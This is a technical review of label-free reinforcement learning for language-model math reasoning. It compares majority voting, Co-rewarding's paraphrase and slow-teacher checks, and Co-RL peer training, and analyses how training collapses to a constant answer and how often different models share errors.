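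At the start of training, the measured errors were nearly unrelated. For Qwen3-4B-Base, their coherence was at most 0.0004, about the same as for a random reward. Answer-key updates computed on two separate halves of the questions had a cosine similarity of 0.61, and an answer-key update on one half had a similarity of 0.60 to a majority-vote update on the other. After correction for sampling noise, the expected directions of answer-key and majority-vote updates matched within the margin of error on all five models. The first batch had 76 questions with a wrong majority answer, and by a first-order estimate, the combined update made the correct answer more likely on 82% of them. A question's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in its output, so the rest of the batch outweighed its wrong label.

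The result holds as long as errors are specific to individual questions. Wilson and colleagues could flip up to 30% of the correct rewards at random without changing the direction of the update. When they flipped the same share by one rule for all questions, targeting the longest correct and the shortest incorrect responses, the direction no longer matched. A drift towards a constant answer is also an error shared across questions, because wrong labels that are all 0 push the update the same way on every question. The cancellation of errors therefore helps early in training but fails once the labels begin to converge.

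The measurements have two further limits. The comparison leaves out questions that every rollout gets wrong, because the answer key gives no update on them, even though the majority vote can still reinforce a wrong answer. For Qwen3-4B-Base, it kept 164 of 256 questions. The coherence figures come from the starting model and from steps 10 and 20, long before the collapses at several hundred steps. Wilson and colleagues call the match local, and their run with an answer key ended with more accurate majority answers on held-out problems.

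### Improvement from wrong labels

He et al. tested an extreme case with 32 DAPO problems on which the starting model's majority answer was wrong and had more than 40% of the votes. Only one or two labels were correct at a few early steps, and none was correct after step 100. The policy became steadily more consistent on these wrong answers, yet its accuracy on the AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 competition problems improved.

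Some individual rewards could be correct even though the labels were wrong. But more than 40% of rollouts matched the label, so fewer than 60% of the rewards could be right, and that share shrank as agreement grew. Some of the gain may not depend on the labels. Rahman and colleagues cite earlier work in which random or incorrect rewards sometimes worked as well as correct ones, and He and colleagues cite an explanation that attributes early gains to learning the right output format.

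A smaller experiment suggests when the effect carries over to other problems. He et al. trained the model on one problem at a time, rewarding low entropy instead of agreement. In 22 of 25 cases, training only made the model more certain of the answer it already preferred. They then trained on six problems where the most confident rollout was usually wrong, and the model's answers to two other problems changed from wrong to correct. On both, its most confident rollouts had already tended to be right in the earlier runs. A general increase in certainty helps on questions where the model's most confident answers tend to be right, even if the training question is not one of them. These runs used at most 32 problems, far fewer than the runs that collapsed, so they do not show that wrong majorities are harmless in a large set.

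### Telling a constant answer from separate errors

The self-agreement reward and the majority ratio approach 1 in both cases, so neither can distinguish them. Other measurements can:

| Measurement | One constant answer | Confident errors on separate questions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of questions with the same majority answer | Approaches 1 | Stays near the share among correct answers |
| Accuracy on held-out questions | Falls to the share of questions with that answer | Levels off, often above its starting point |
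| Final answer and reasoning | The answer contradicts the reasoning, or the reasoning is gone | The reasoning should still lead to the answer |
| KL divergence from the starting model | Can jump suddenly | Stayed small in the 32-problem run |

Some familiar warning signs are less reliable. Labels can all be wrong without the answer being constant, as in the run on 32 problems with wrong majority answers, which kept improving elsewhere. Token entropy fell under majority voting in He and colleagues' runs, but Shafayat and colleagues' collapsed model wrote nearly random text before its boxed 1. The size of the KL divergence is also weak evidence, because the 512-problem run collapsed at only about twice the KL divergence of the stable 32-problem run.

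The most direct sign of collapse is a steady rise in the share of questions with the same majority answer, which a developer can measure without an answer key. This would reveal a drift towards a constant answer, but not a shortcut that produces many different answers, such as returning the largest number in each question. To detect such a shortcut, a developer would need to test the model on held-out questions with known answers or compare its final answers with the reasoning before them.

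## Training runs checked by paraphrased questions or a slowly updated teacher

The stability calculation predicts that a paraphrase check cannot rule out collapse to a constant answer and that a slowly updated teacher only delays it. Co-rewarding (Zhang et al., ICLR 2026) tested both checks. Training with paraphrases stayed stable on one set of questions but collapsed on another, while training with a slow teacher stayed stable on both.

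### The three versions of Co-rewarding

Version I is the paraphrase check, in which Qwen3-32B rewrites each training question with a new scenario. In one original question, Sam earns 60 dollars for each day he works and loses 30 for each day he does not. He has 660 dollars at the end of 20 days, and the task is to find how many days he missed. In the rewrite, a contractor earns 60 dollars for each day on schedule and pays a fine of 30 for each day of delay. The answer to both is 6. All four numbers are also the same, so a shortcut that works on the original could also work on the paraphrase.

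The policy produces eight rollouts to each wording and trains on all sixteen, with the majority labels swapped between wordings.

Version II takes its labels from the EMA teacher, and the policy and teacher each generate eight rollouts. The teacher is also the reference model for GRPO's penalty, so there is no need to store another model. The penalty therefore keeps the policy close to a teacher that is gradually updated toward it, rather than close to the policy's starting point.

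Version III combines the two, so the teacher labels each question from its paraphrase. Both models answer both wordings, which takes 32 rollouts per question.

Zhang and colleagues trained six models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Llama families, though not every model on every dataset. The datasets were 7,500 MATH questions, the 14,109 questions of DAPO-14k (the English part of the DAPO collection) and 7,000 questions from OpenRS. Each step used 128 questions. The MATH runs took 170 to 220 steps, or three to four passes through the data, and the DAPO-14k runs took 300 to 330 steps, or about three passes. The OpenRS runs ended after 100 to 130 steps, too early to add much evidence about stability. For comparison, the researchers trained the same models with rewards based on an answer key, plain majority voting and two confidence measures, low entropy and self-certainty.

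### Stable on MATH, collapsed on DAPO-14k

Zhang and colleagues tracked accuracy on 5,000 held-out MATH questions during training. Majority voting and both confidence rewards collapsed whether the training set was MATH or DAPO-14k. Version I stayed stable in training on MATH but collapsed on DAPO-14k, and Version II stayed stable on both.

The benchmark scores follow the same pattern. The table shows average percent accuracy on four mathematics tests: MATH-500, GSM8K (grade-school word problems), AMC and AIME 2024.

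| Training set and model | Majority vote | I | II | III | Answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Qwen3-8B-Base | 58.6 | 60.3 | 60.3 | 59.9 | 60.3 |
| MATH, Qwen3-4B-Base | 55.7 | 57.5 | 56.2 | 57.7 | 58.6 |
| MATH, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 38.8 | 40.9 | 40.6 | 41.8 | 39.7 |
| DAPO-14k, Qwen3-8B-Base | 57.9 | 57.4 | 61.3 | 61.3 | 65.0 |
| DAPO-14k, Qwen3-4B-Base | 46.9 | 51.0 | 58.1 | 58.4 | 60.6 |
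| DAPO-14k, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 35.0 | 36.1 | 39.0 | 38.9 | 40.7 |

On MATH, versions I and II score within about a point of each other. On DAPO-14k, version I scores close to majority voting for two of the three models, while version II beats majority voting by 3 to 11 points. Version III does about as well as version II on DAPO-14k. Version II didn't collapse in these runs, so there was no collapse for added paraphrases to prevent.

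These averages understate the difference in stability because the majority-vote scores come from before the collapse. Zhang and colleagues list scores from before and after the collapse for Qwen3-4B-Base on DAPO-14k, and the pre-collapse scores are identical to those in their main comparison.

| Qwen3-4B-Base on DAPO-14k | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AMC | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.15 | 71.2 | 21.08 | 4.58 |
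| Majority vote, before collapse | 64.06 | 73.4 | 40.81 | 9.17 |
| Majority vote, after collapse | 4.85 | 2.8 | 1.36 | 0.00 |
| Version I | 75.89 | 73.8 | 43.83 | 10.63 |
| Version II | 91.89 | 77.8 | 48.49 | 14.27 |
| Version III | 90.45 | 79.2 | 48.95 | 15.10 |
| Answer key | 85.14 | 83.6 | 52.86 | 20.63 |

Version I also collapsed on this training set, but 75.89% on GSM8K is far too high for a collapsed model, so its scores presumably also come from an earlier checkpoint. To find such a checkpoint, a developer needs questions with known answers, which label-free training is meant to do without. A developer without them might keep training and end up with the model in the third row. The gap between 64.06% and 91.89% therefore understates the practical value of stability.

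GSM8K is also the most favorable of the four tests for version II, which beats training with the answer key there but trails it by 4 to 6 points on the other three. The model starts out failing three quarters of GSM8K's grade-school problems, yet it solves 71% of the competition-style problems in MATH-500. Lack of ability should not explain the low starting score, so much of the early gain on GSM8K probably comes from learning to present the answer in the expected form.

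The collapsed majority-vote model had the same fault as the science model that boxed 0 after correct working. In one example, it worked out the correct answer, 142, and then gave 0. The collapse did little damage on tests that do not use a boxed answer. Accuracy went from 53.00% to 52.75% on CRUX, which asks what short programs return, and from 51.06% to 50.19% on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. With the entropy reward, CRUX accuracy fell from 50.75% to 31.75%. These scores suggest that majority-vote training can ruin the final answer while leaving the ability to reason mostly intact, and they are much broader evidence for this than a few printed rollouts.

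### Why the paraphrase check failed on DAPO-14k

Zhang and colleagues suggest that rewriting changed the MATH questions more than the DAPO-14k questions. They had a large model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, score the original and rewritten questions on richness of background, complexity of vocabulary and complexity of sentences. On MATH, the rewrites scored 4.9%, 4.8% and 9.1% higher than the originals, in that order. On DAPO-14k, the differences were 4.7%, 2.0% and 4.2%.

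The explanation is plausible. If a rewrite were identical to its original, version I would become ordinary majority voting with a second set of rollouts, so more varied rewriting should move training further from self-agreement. However, the scores measure how much richer or more complex the text became, not how different it is from the original, and two training sets are too few to establish a relationship.

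The explanation also covers only strategies that depend on the question's wording. If the DAPO-14k run ended in a constant answer, better paraphrases would not have prevented it, because that answer stays the same however the question is worded. The published case study includes outputs from the collapsed majority-vote model but none from a collapsed version I, so what version I converged on is unknown.

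Other evidence suggests that the difference between the datasets has little to do with paraphrasing. The Qwen3-14B-Base runs by Shafayat and colleagues showed the same difference under plain majority voting, without rewritten questions. DAPO's problems are harder, so a model's answers to each question probably agree less at the start, and DAPO-14k has almost twice as many questions as the MATH set. In Ding's model, both make collapse more likely.

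The DAPO-14k runs were also about 50% longer. No MATH run went past 220 steps, so version I might have collapsed on MATH too if training had continued to step 330. Training on a random half of DAPO-14k for 220 steps, and on MATH for 330, would help separate these explanations.

Version I still did better on MATH than the theory predicts. In the two-answer model, paraphrasing has only a small advantage over self-agreement, and none if the network treats the two wordings as separate questions. But version I stayed stable in a setting where majority voting collapsed. Errors that depend on wording may have contributed more to those collapses than the constant answer alone would suggest.

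A difference in settings could also have contributed. The weight on the penalty for moving away from the reference model was 0.005 in version I and 0.001 in versions II and III. Zhang and colleagues say that the baselines used the same setup, but it is unclear which of the two values majority voting had. If it was 0.001, the stronger penalty may account for some of version I's stability on MATH. It cannot explain why version II outlasted version I on DAPO-14k, because version I collapsed there despite having the stronger penalty and a fixed reference model.

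### Cross-labelling or more questions

Unlike ordinary majority voting, Version I trains on twice as many questions and swaps the labels between wordings. To separate the effects of these two changes, Zhang and colleagues also trained on both wordings without swapping, so each question kept the label from its own majority vote. The table again shows averages over the four mathematics tests after training on MATH.

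| Training method | Qwen3-8B-Base | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, original questions | 58.6 | 38.8 |
| Majority vote, rewritten questions | 58.9 | 38.2 |
| Majority vote, both wordings | 59.8 | 40.0 |
| Version I | 60.3 | 40.9 |

The extra questions alone account for about two thirds of version I's gain over majority voting for Qwen3-8B-Base and nearly 60% for the Llama model. On GSM8K, Qwen3-8B-Base scored 93.48% when trained on both wordings without swapping and 93.70% with version I, a difference of about three questions out of 1,319. The Llama model scored higher on GSM8K without swapping, at 80.52% against 79.45% with version I. These are single scores without a spread across repeated runs, and differences this small could easily be noise.

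In their conference slides, Zhang and colleagues nevertheless attribute "the crucial gains" to cross-labelling. The final scores don't support a claim that strong. They are also a poor test of whether cross-labelling prevents collapse, since a score taken before a collapse can't show whether one followed. The accuracy of the majority vote during training is better evidence. In runs on MATH with three Qwen models, this accuracy peaked early and then fell sharply under majority voting, especially on the harder questions, but held steady under version I on both wordings.

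The results did not depend heavily on the quality of the rewrites. When Qwen3-8B rewrote the questions instead of Qwen3-32B, Qwen3-8B-Base still reached 92.72% on GSM8K and slightly improved on AMC. Rewriting by Qwen3-1.7B lowered GSM8K to 87.41%, but that model produced usable rewrites for only 2,060 of the 7,500 questions, and Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the drop to the smaller training set. The result with Qwen3-8B also makes it less likely that version I works only because a much stronger model has restated the problems.

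### A teacher that never moves

Version II's main ablation (a run with one component removed) stops updating the teacher, so it remains a copy of the initial policy, like the frozen teacher in the theory. Its label accuracy stayed nearly flat throughout training, at about 25% with Qwen3-4B-Base on DAPO-14k. In the same setting, the moving teacher's label accuracy rose steadily, while majority voting's rose briefly and then fell to almost zero.

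Fixed weights guarantee a nearly flat line. It shows that the labels did not deteriorate, but not how the policy behaved.

Zhang and colleagues compared final scores for two models, two training sets and eight benchmarks, including tests of code and general knowledge. Training with the frozen teacher gave a lower score than training with the moving teacher in 29 of the 32 comparisons and tied in one. Some gaps were large, such as on GSM8K, where Qwen3-8B-Base trained on DAPO-14k reached 94.01% with the moving teacher and 88.40% with the frozen one. But on DAPO-14k, the frozen teacher beat the scores majority voting reached before it collapsed in 11 of 16 comparisons, so labels that never improve can be about as useful as majority voting at its best.

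The ablation freezes the teacher, which is also the reference model, so it changes the labels and also penalizes the policy for moving away from its starting point. Some of the lost accuracy could come from this penalty rather than from worse labels, though a large effect is unlikely because the penalty's weight is only 0.001. A run with a frozen labelling model and a separate moving reference would settle the question.

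Zhang and colleagues' results with the frozen teacher support their claim that labels need to improve. A long run with the frozen teacher on DAPO-14k that recorded the policy's own accuracy would be more useful for the argument about collapse, because in the two-answer model a frozen teacher is the only setup in which the policy can never gain by switching to a new constant answer, however long training lasts.

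### How far the moving teacher moved

The comparison between a frozen and a moving teacher depends on how much the second one moves. With the published settings of 0.99 and 0.9999, the printed formula for the teacher's weighting becomes

$$\alpha_k = 1 - 0.00495\left(1 + \cos\frac{\pi k}{K}\right),$$

where $k$ is the current step and $K$ the total number of steps. The teacher keeps a share $\alpha_k$ of its old weights at each step, so the share of the initial model still present at the end is the product of all the $\alpha_k$, which is approximately

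$$\prod_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_k \approx e^{-0.00495\,(K-1)}.$$

For $K = 330$, the exponent is about −1.63 and the share is about 20%.

| Run | Steps | Initial weights left in the final teacher |
|---|---|---|
| OpenRS | 100–130 | 61–53% |
| MATH | 170–220 | 43–34% |
| DAPO-14k | 300–330 | 23–20% |
| Hypothetical longer run | 1,000 | 0.7% |

These shares describe the teacher's weights, and its answers need not change in the same proportion. The shares also understate how much the teacher resembles the initial model, because the policies averaged into it early in training have barely changed from that model.

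The teacher changes mostly early in the run. In the last quarter of a 330-step run, about 80 steps, it replaces only 4% of its weights. If the policy drifted towards a constant answer during that time, the labels would hardly change, and the policy would lose reward almost as it would with a frozen teacher.

This calculation assumes one teacher update per training step. The published pseudocode places the update inside the loop over the questions in a batch, but the loop is probably shorthand, because it also updates the policy after every question, which does not fit the stated batch size of 128. Read literally, the pseudocode would update the teacher 128 times per step. The teacher would then close about 72% of its distance to the policy in each early step, which is hardly slow.

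The runs show that a slow teacher can outlast majority voting over the same number of steps on the same data. A 330-step run processes about 42,000 questions, counting repeats, which is more than twice the roughly 19,000 that the DAPO run by Shafayat and colleagues had processed when its model answered every problem with 1. The comparison is rough because the number of updates matters too, and the DAPO run made almost four times as many.

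The results don't show whether the teacher prevents collapse or only delays it beyond the last step. The calculation for an EMA teacher predicts delay, and a run that ends while the initial weights still make up a fifth of the teacher is too short to test that prediction. Extending the schedule to 1,000 steps would be a harder test, because the initial weights would then almost disappear from the teacher. An even harder test would keep $\alpha$ at 0.99 throughout, so that the labels could follow the policy to the end. If version II stayed stable for several thousand steps under those conditions, the two-answer model would be missing something important about language models.

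### What a slow teacher costs

Labels that change slowly can also limit how much the policy improves. Zhang and colleagues trained two models directly on the 83 problems of the AMC test, without using the answers, and sampled 64 responses to each problem. The table gives the average accuracy of those responses and the number of problems with at least one correct response.

| Labels | Qwen2.5-7B: accuracy | Problems solved at least once | Qwen3-8B-Base: accuracy | Problems solved at least once |
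|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.3% | 63 | 21.0% | 72 |
| Majority vote | 44.4% | 71 | 51.4% | 71 |
| Version I | 45.8% | 61 | 53.6% | 70 |
| Version II | 41.6% | 73 | 49.3% | 76 |

Version II had the lowest average accuracy of the trained models but solved the most problems at least once. Version I was the most accurate on average but solved the fewest problems at least once, and both models solved fewer this way than they had before training. This fits the two-answer model, in which a paraphrase check sharpens an undecided policy up to 1.5 times as fast as self-agreement and a lagging teacher sharpens it more slowly. With so few problems, there was probably little risk of collapse for the slow teacher to prevent, so the delay mostly lowered accuracy.

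Yang and colleagues also found that version II is not always more accurate when they independently re-ran it as a baseline for Co-RL. They followed the Co-rewarding recipe but trained on the three harder levels of MATH and sampled 12 responses per question. The table gives average scores on seven tests of mathematics, code and science.

| Model | Before training | Majority vote | Version II | Answer key |
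|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 42.1 | 47.3 | 45.6 | 47.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 38.7 | 43.1 | 41.8 | 43.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.4 | 54.9 | 55.8 | 57.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 44.7 | 46.1 | 46.6 | 47.1 |

Version II scores lower than plain majority voting on both smaller models and leads by less than a point on the larger ones. On the three mathematics tests alone, it trails on every model except Qwen2.5-7B. On the coding test LiveCodeBench, however, that model scored 15.4% with Version II against 24.3% with majority voting. The original experiments had a similar gap for the same model, 8.25% against 15.45%, so this weakness is probably not specific to the re-run.

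The re-run compares peak accuracy, not stability. Yang and colleagues report that majority voting declined late in training and finished about 22 points behind their own method on MATH-500, for both Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In their benchmark table, the MATH-500 gaps are only 2 and 5 points, so the majority-vote scores there must come from before most of the decline. A developer who can recognise that point in training may do as well with plain majority voting on a small model. Otherwise, the slow teacher is the safer choice for runs of this length.

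## Training runs checked by a separately trained model

Co-RL, the method of Yang and colleagues, takes its labels from a second model with its own weights, whereas a slowly updated teacher gets its weights from the policy. A bias can therefore pass between the two Co-RL models only through the labels they exchange. Training stayed stable in the published runs, including some where majority voting failed. But the runs were short, and it is hard to tell how much of the benefit comes from separate weights and how much from pairing models that make different mistakes.

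### Two models and two passes through MATH

The main language runs each train a Qwen2.5 model alongside a Llama model of similar size. The smaller pair is Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and the larger pair is Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Both pairs train on the MATH problems at difficulty levels 3 to 5. Each vote uses 12 rollouts, and a tie goes to the answer sampled first. Each model trains with GRPO on batches of 128 problems for two passes through the data.

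Yang and colleagues vary how much the partners differ. In the "same family" version, both start as copies of one base model. The "different family" version uses the pairs above, and a third version also gives one partner problems that a DeepSeek model has reworded. Three further runs each arrange Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and a third model (Qwen3-1.7B, Phi-4-mini-Instruct or Granite-3.3-2B-Instruct) in a ring. They also pair models that read images, with 8 rollouts per problem and a single pass.

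### A gap of 22 points or of 2

By the end of training, both larger models scored about 22 points lower on MATH-500 with majority voting than with Co-RL. Under majority voting, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy collapsed, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's declined steadily. The two 3B models did not collapse under majority voting, but they scored lower than with Co-RL for most of training.

Co-RL also preserved the spread of rewards within each group of rollouts, which a policy that always gave the same answer would lose. Under the low-entropy reward, this spread fell rapidly towards 0, while responses grew to the 3,072-token limit and accuracy collapsed.

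Co-RL's advantage is much smaller in the benchmark scores, which for majority voting must come from an earlier checkpoint. Over seven tests, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 58.3% with Co-RL, 54.9% with majority voting and 57.9% with the answer key. On MATH-500, Co-RL scored 76.4% and majority voting 74.4%. Yang and colleagues say which checkpoint they used for only one majority-vote model, Granite. They took the best one before the collapse, and probably did much the same for Qwen2.5-7B.

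Co-RL therefore adds 3.4 points to the average for a developer who already knows when to stop majority voting, and MATH-500 contributes only 0.3 of them. In the three-model rings, four of the five models scored 1.2 to 1.6 points higher than with majority voting, while Qwen3-1.7B gained no advantage.

MATH contains 12,500 problems, so two passes through all or part of it take fewer than 200 steps at this batch size. The paraphrase version of Co-rewarding stayed stable on MATH for about as long, and in the two-answer model, two equally matched peers protect against a shared push no better than a paraphrase check does. Staying stable on MATH for this long is therefore weak evidence that separate weights protect against a shared push. DAPO-14k would be a harder test, because the paraphrase version collapsed there.

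### Separate weights or different models

The "same family" runs come closest to isolating the effect of separate weights, because the partner models start out identical. The table shows average scores on the seven tests.

| Training method | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.1 | 38.7 |
| Majority vote | 47.3 | 43.1 |
| Co-RL, two copies of one model | 48.7 | 42.7 |
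| Co-RL, different families | 48.5 | 43.7 |
| Co-RL, different families and rewording | 49.3 | 43.9 |
| Answer key | 47.4 | 43.0 |

For Qwen, separate weights raise the average score by 1.4 points over majority voting, and switching to a partner from another model family then lowers it by 0.2. For Llama, separate weights lower the average by 0.4 points, and switching families then raises it by 1.0. Three of the seven tests have fewer than 200 questions, which alone gives each average a standard error of about one point. Part of this error cancels when two methods answer the same questions, but the differences are still too small to show how much of the gain comes from separate weights and how much from a different family.

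The benefit in Theorem 1 comes entirely from pairing models that differ, so the theorem gives little reason to expect a gain from two identical copies. If both copies answer a question correctly with probability $p$, their probabilities sum to more than 1 exactly when $p > ½$, which is also the condition for a model trained alone.

Yang and colleagues found that, at the end of training, the partners' majority votes matched on 79.8% of problems for two copies of one model, 68.4% for models from different families, and 60.4% for different families with rewording. Across twelve runs, lower agreement was associated with larger gains (correlation 0.88). These figures show that no pair had reached a common constant answer, which would have put agreement at 100%.

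But low agreement does not always mean that the partners can correct each other, because models of unequal ability have to disagree on some problems. In a separate test on MATH-500, votes from the co-trained Qwen2.5-7B were right on 80.0% of problems and votes from its Llama partner on 62.0%. The two must differ on at least 18% of the problems, even if Llama never solves one that Qwen misses. Qwen cannot learn anything from disagreements in which it is right and Llama is wrong.

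The same problem affects the error measurements that Yang and colleagues made before training. They gave each model one attempt at each of 500 MATH problems and compared the results in pairs. They also paired some models with themselves to measure how much two attempts by the same model differ.

| Pair | Exactly one right | Both wrong | Both wrong with the same answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, two attempts | 19.0% | 25.4% | 5.2% |
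| Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-3B | 24.2% | 30.2% | 3.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B | 29.4% | 28.6% | 1.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, two attempts | 22.0% | 37.4% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B and MiniCPM3-4B | 29.4% | 39.6% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B | 31.2% | 37.0% | 2.4% |

In every pair of models from different families, exactly one model answered correctly on at least 29.4% of problems, while no pair within a family exceeded 24.6%. Yang and colleagues take this as evidence that models from different families can correct each other more often.

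However, the first column adds up corrections in both directions. The results from pairing each model with itself imply an accuracy of about 65% for Qwen2.5-7B and 50% for Llama-3.1-8B. Only one of the two models solved 29.4% of the problems, so Qwen alone must have solved about 22% and Llama alone about 7%. A second attempt by Qwen would have corrected its first on 9.5% of problems. This comparison understates Llama's contribution, because many of Qwen's self-corrections fix random slips that a majority vote would also remove. Still, most of the added diversity in this pair lets Qwen correct Llama.

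### The same budget without an exchange of labels

Co-RL trains two models, so its advantage could come from the extra computation. To check this, Yang and colleagues trained the models in each pair separately with majority voting. At test time, each prediction was a vote over eight rollouts, either all from one model or four from each. The scores in the table are averages over GSM8K, MATH-500 and AMC.

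| Models voting | Trained separately | Trained with Co-RL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 65.6 | 65.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 49.8 | 59.9 |
| Both 3B models | 64.9 | 66.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.0 | 73.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 60.5 | 63.6 |
| Both larger models | 69.7 | 72.3 |

Co-RL leads in every row, so neither a second model nor a joint vote can explain its whole advantage. The weaker model gained more in both pairs. This was also true when Yang and colleagues trained two image-reading models, Qwen2.5-VL-3B and InternVL3.5-2B, on each of two datasets. The weaker Qwen2.5-VL-3B gained 3.2 and 4.9 points over separate training, while InternVL3.5-2B gained 0.5 and 1.4. Some of the benefit therefore seems to come from the weaker model simply learning from the stronger one, though the stronger model also improved.

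Llama-3.2-3B's 10-point gain, the largest in the table, may be overstated. Most of it comes from GSM8K, where the model scored 87.3% with Co-RL and 65.7% after separate training. In the main benchmark comparison, the separately trained Llama model scored 77.9% on GSM8K without voting. A vote over eight rollouts usually raises accuracy, so the lower score with voting suggests a different checkpoint or an error in extracting the answers.

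This test also provides little evidence about stability. The separately trained Qwen2.5-7B scored 80.2% on MATH-500, slightly above the 80.0% of its Co-RL counterpart, so its checkpoint must predate the collapse.

### Labels in one direction and in both

A policy can influence its peer's labels only if the peer learns from it. Yang and colleagues prevented this influence by having a 3B model provide labels for a partner without learning from that partner. The partner averaged 55.8, which was 1.6 points lower than the 57.4 it averaged when the two models trained each other. Freezing the teacher in Co-rewarding also lowered scores.

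*LLMs as a Jury* includes another test of one-way labels. The method samples several solutions to each problem, keeps those that match a label and fine-tunes the policy on them. For Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, labels from a consensus of other models raised accuracy on the main mathematics test by 4.5 points, compared with 1.5 points for labels from the policy's own majority vote. With a 7B policy, the advantage disappeared on MATH-500, where the other models' labels added 8.5 points and the policy's own added 9.0. Outside labels may therefore matter less when the policy's own votes are already good. The experiment compares label quality and has no long feedback loop that could collapse.

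A method can also pool the votes of several models. *Wisdom of the Crowd* (Yuan, Tang and colleagues, 2025) did this with Qwen2.5-7B, GLM-4-9B, InternLM3-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. All four models answered each of 700 MATH problems and trained on the same pooled label. The method weighted each model's votes by its self-consistency, the share of its rollouts that gave its most common answer. On four mathematics tests, training on the pooled label beat training each model on its own majority vote by 0.2 to 1.5 points per model. It also raised the accuracy of the four models' joint vote from 48.7% to 50.9%. Separate training improved each model's individual accuracy but lowered the joint vote's accuracy to 48.1%.

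Unlike Co-RL, this method lets a model vote on its own label, and the weighting favours a model that has collapsed. If a share $s$ of a model's $K$ rollouts gives its most common answer, that answer receives $s \times sK = s^2K$ weighted votes from the model. A collapsed model with $s = 1$ contributes $K$. Three healthy models that each give the correct answer in half their rollouts ($s = 0.5$) contribute $0.75K$ together, so the collapsed model sets the label for all four. The three can outvote it only if their $s$ is above 0.58. Yuan and colleagues justify the weights by showing that self-consistency and accuracy have correlations of 0.89 to 0.99 on MATH-500, but a collapse breaks this relationship.

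### How often different models make the same mistake

Yuan and colleagues assume that each model has its own bias and that the biases are independent and average out. They consider this reasonable because the models come from different developers and learned from different data. Co-RL needs a weaker version of the assumption, since a model can correct a peer's mistake only if it doesn't make the same one.

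Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested how much models differ on two sets of multiple-choice answers, one from 349 models on 12,032 questions and the other from 71 models on 14,042 questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 42.3% of the time in the first set and 60% in the second. If they had chosen randomly among the wrong options, they would have matched 12.7% and 33.3% of the time.

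Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors, but models with different origins could also share many. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra-X-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. More accurate models also shared more of their errors. In the second set, Kim and colleagues' regression predicts that two models of average accuracy from different companies will give the same wrong answer on about 60% of the questions both miss, and on 74% if both models are one standard deviation more accurate.

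Kim and colleagues also graded models against another model's answers instead of the answer key, much as a peer does in training. This judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It underrated more accurate models because it rejected their correct answers to questions it had gotten wrong.

Random choice is a lenient baseline for matching errors, since some wrong options attract almost every model. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter one for GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. Each model answers every question five times, which gives 25 pairs of answers per question for any two models. The paper estimates the expected rate of matching errors from how often the remaining models match when they are wrong on the same question. This baseline can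 distinguish matches caused by a widely chosen wrong option from matches caused by a special similarity between two models. The distinction hardly matters for training, because a peer that gives the same wrong answer rewards it either way.

Two other studies point the same way but are harder to apply to mathematics:

- In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. If 15 models were each right 70% of the time and erred independently, their majority would be right about 95% of the time.
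- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Part of any such correlation comes from the events themselves, because a surprising outcome makes all reasonable forecasts wrong in the same direction.

Yang and colleagues' measurements are closer to the training runs because their problems are not multiple choice. When Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B both failed, they gave the same wrong answer about 6% of the time, compared with 20% for two attempts by Qwen2.5-7B. Pairing different model families helped less with Qwen2.5-3B and MiniCPM3-4B, which gave the same wrong answer 11% of the time, about as often as two attempts by Qwen2.5-3B.

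These rates probably understate how many wrong labels two peers share, because they come from single attempts, while Co-RL takes its labels from votes over 12 attempts. Voting removes random errors and leaves the answer a model usually gives. Two copies of Qwen2.5-7B made the same mistake on only 5.2% of problems with one attempt each, but their votes would match wherever the model gives one answer much more often than any other, whether or not it is correct. Voting could also raise the rate for models from different families, but the published figures don't show by how much.

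### Why longer training does not expose a shared mistake

Suppose two peers each give the same wrong answer to a question 70% of the time and the correct answer 30% of the time. With three rollouts, the vote yields the correct label 22% of the time. With 12 rollouts and ties broken at random, this falls to 8%. More samples make the wrong label more likely because the vote selects the answer the model gives most often.

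When the peers' votes share a wrong answer to a question, Theorem 1 implies that both peers converge to it and that extra steps make them more certain of it, unless updates from other questions change their answers. If the votes share a wrong answer on 5% of the questions and nothing else changes the peers' answers, training can end with full agreement and an error rate of at least 5%.

Models make fewer mistakes as they improve, so the number that two models share can still fall. But if the trend Kim and colleagues found also holds for open-ended problems, a peer would correct a smaller fraction of the remaining mistakes.

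### Longer runs and a common default answer

None of these error measurements covers the kind of bias that leads to collapse. A model can rarely answer 0 before training and still do so more often once the labels reward it. The default answer can also differ between models, as it did in the self-agreement runs that ended at 1 and at 0.

Yang and colleagues don't discuss limitations of this kind. Neither their main experiments nor their appendices include a much longer run, a search for joint drift, or a pair of models known to share a default. They propose studying how the number, diversity and arrangement of the models affect learning in future work.

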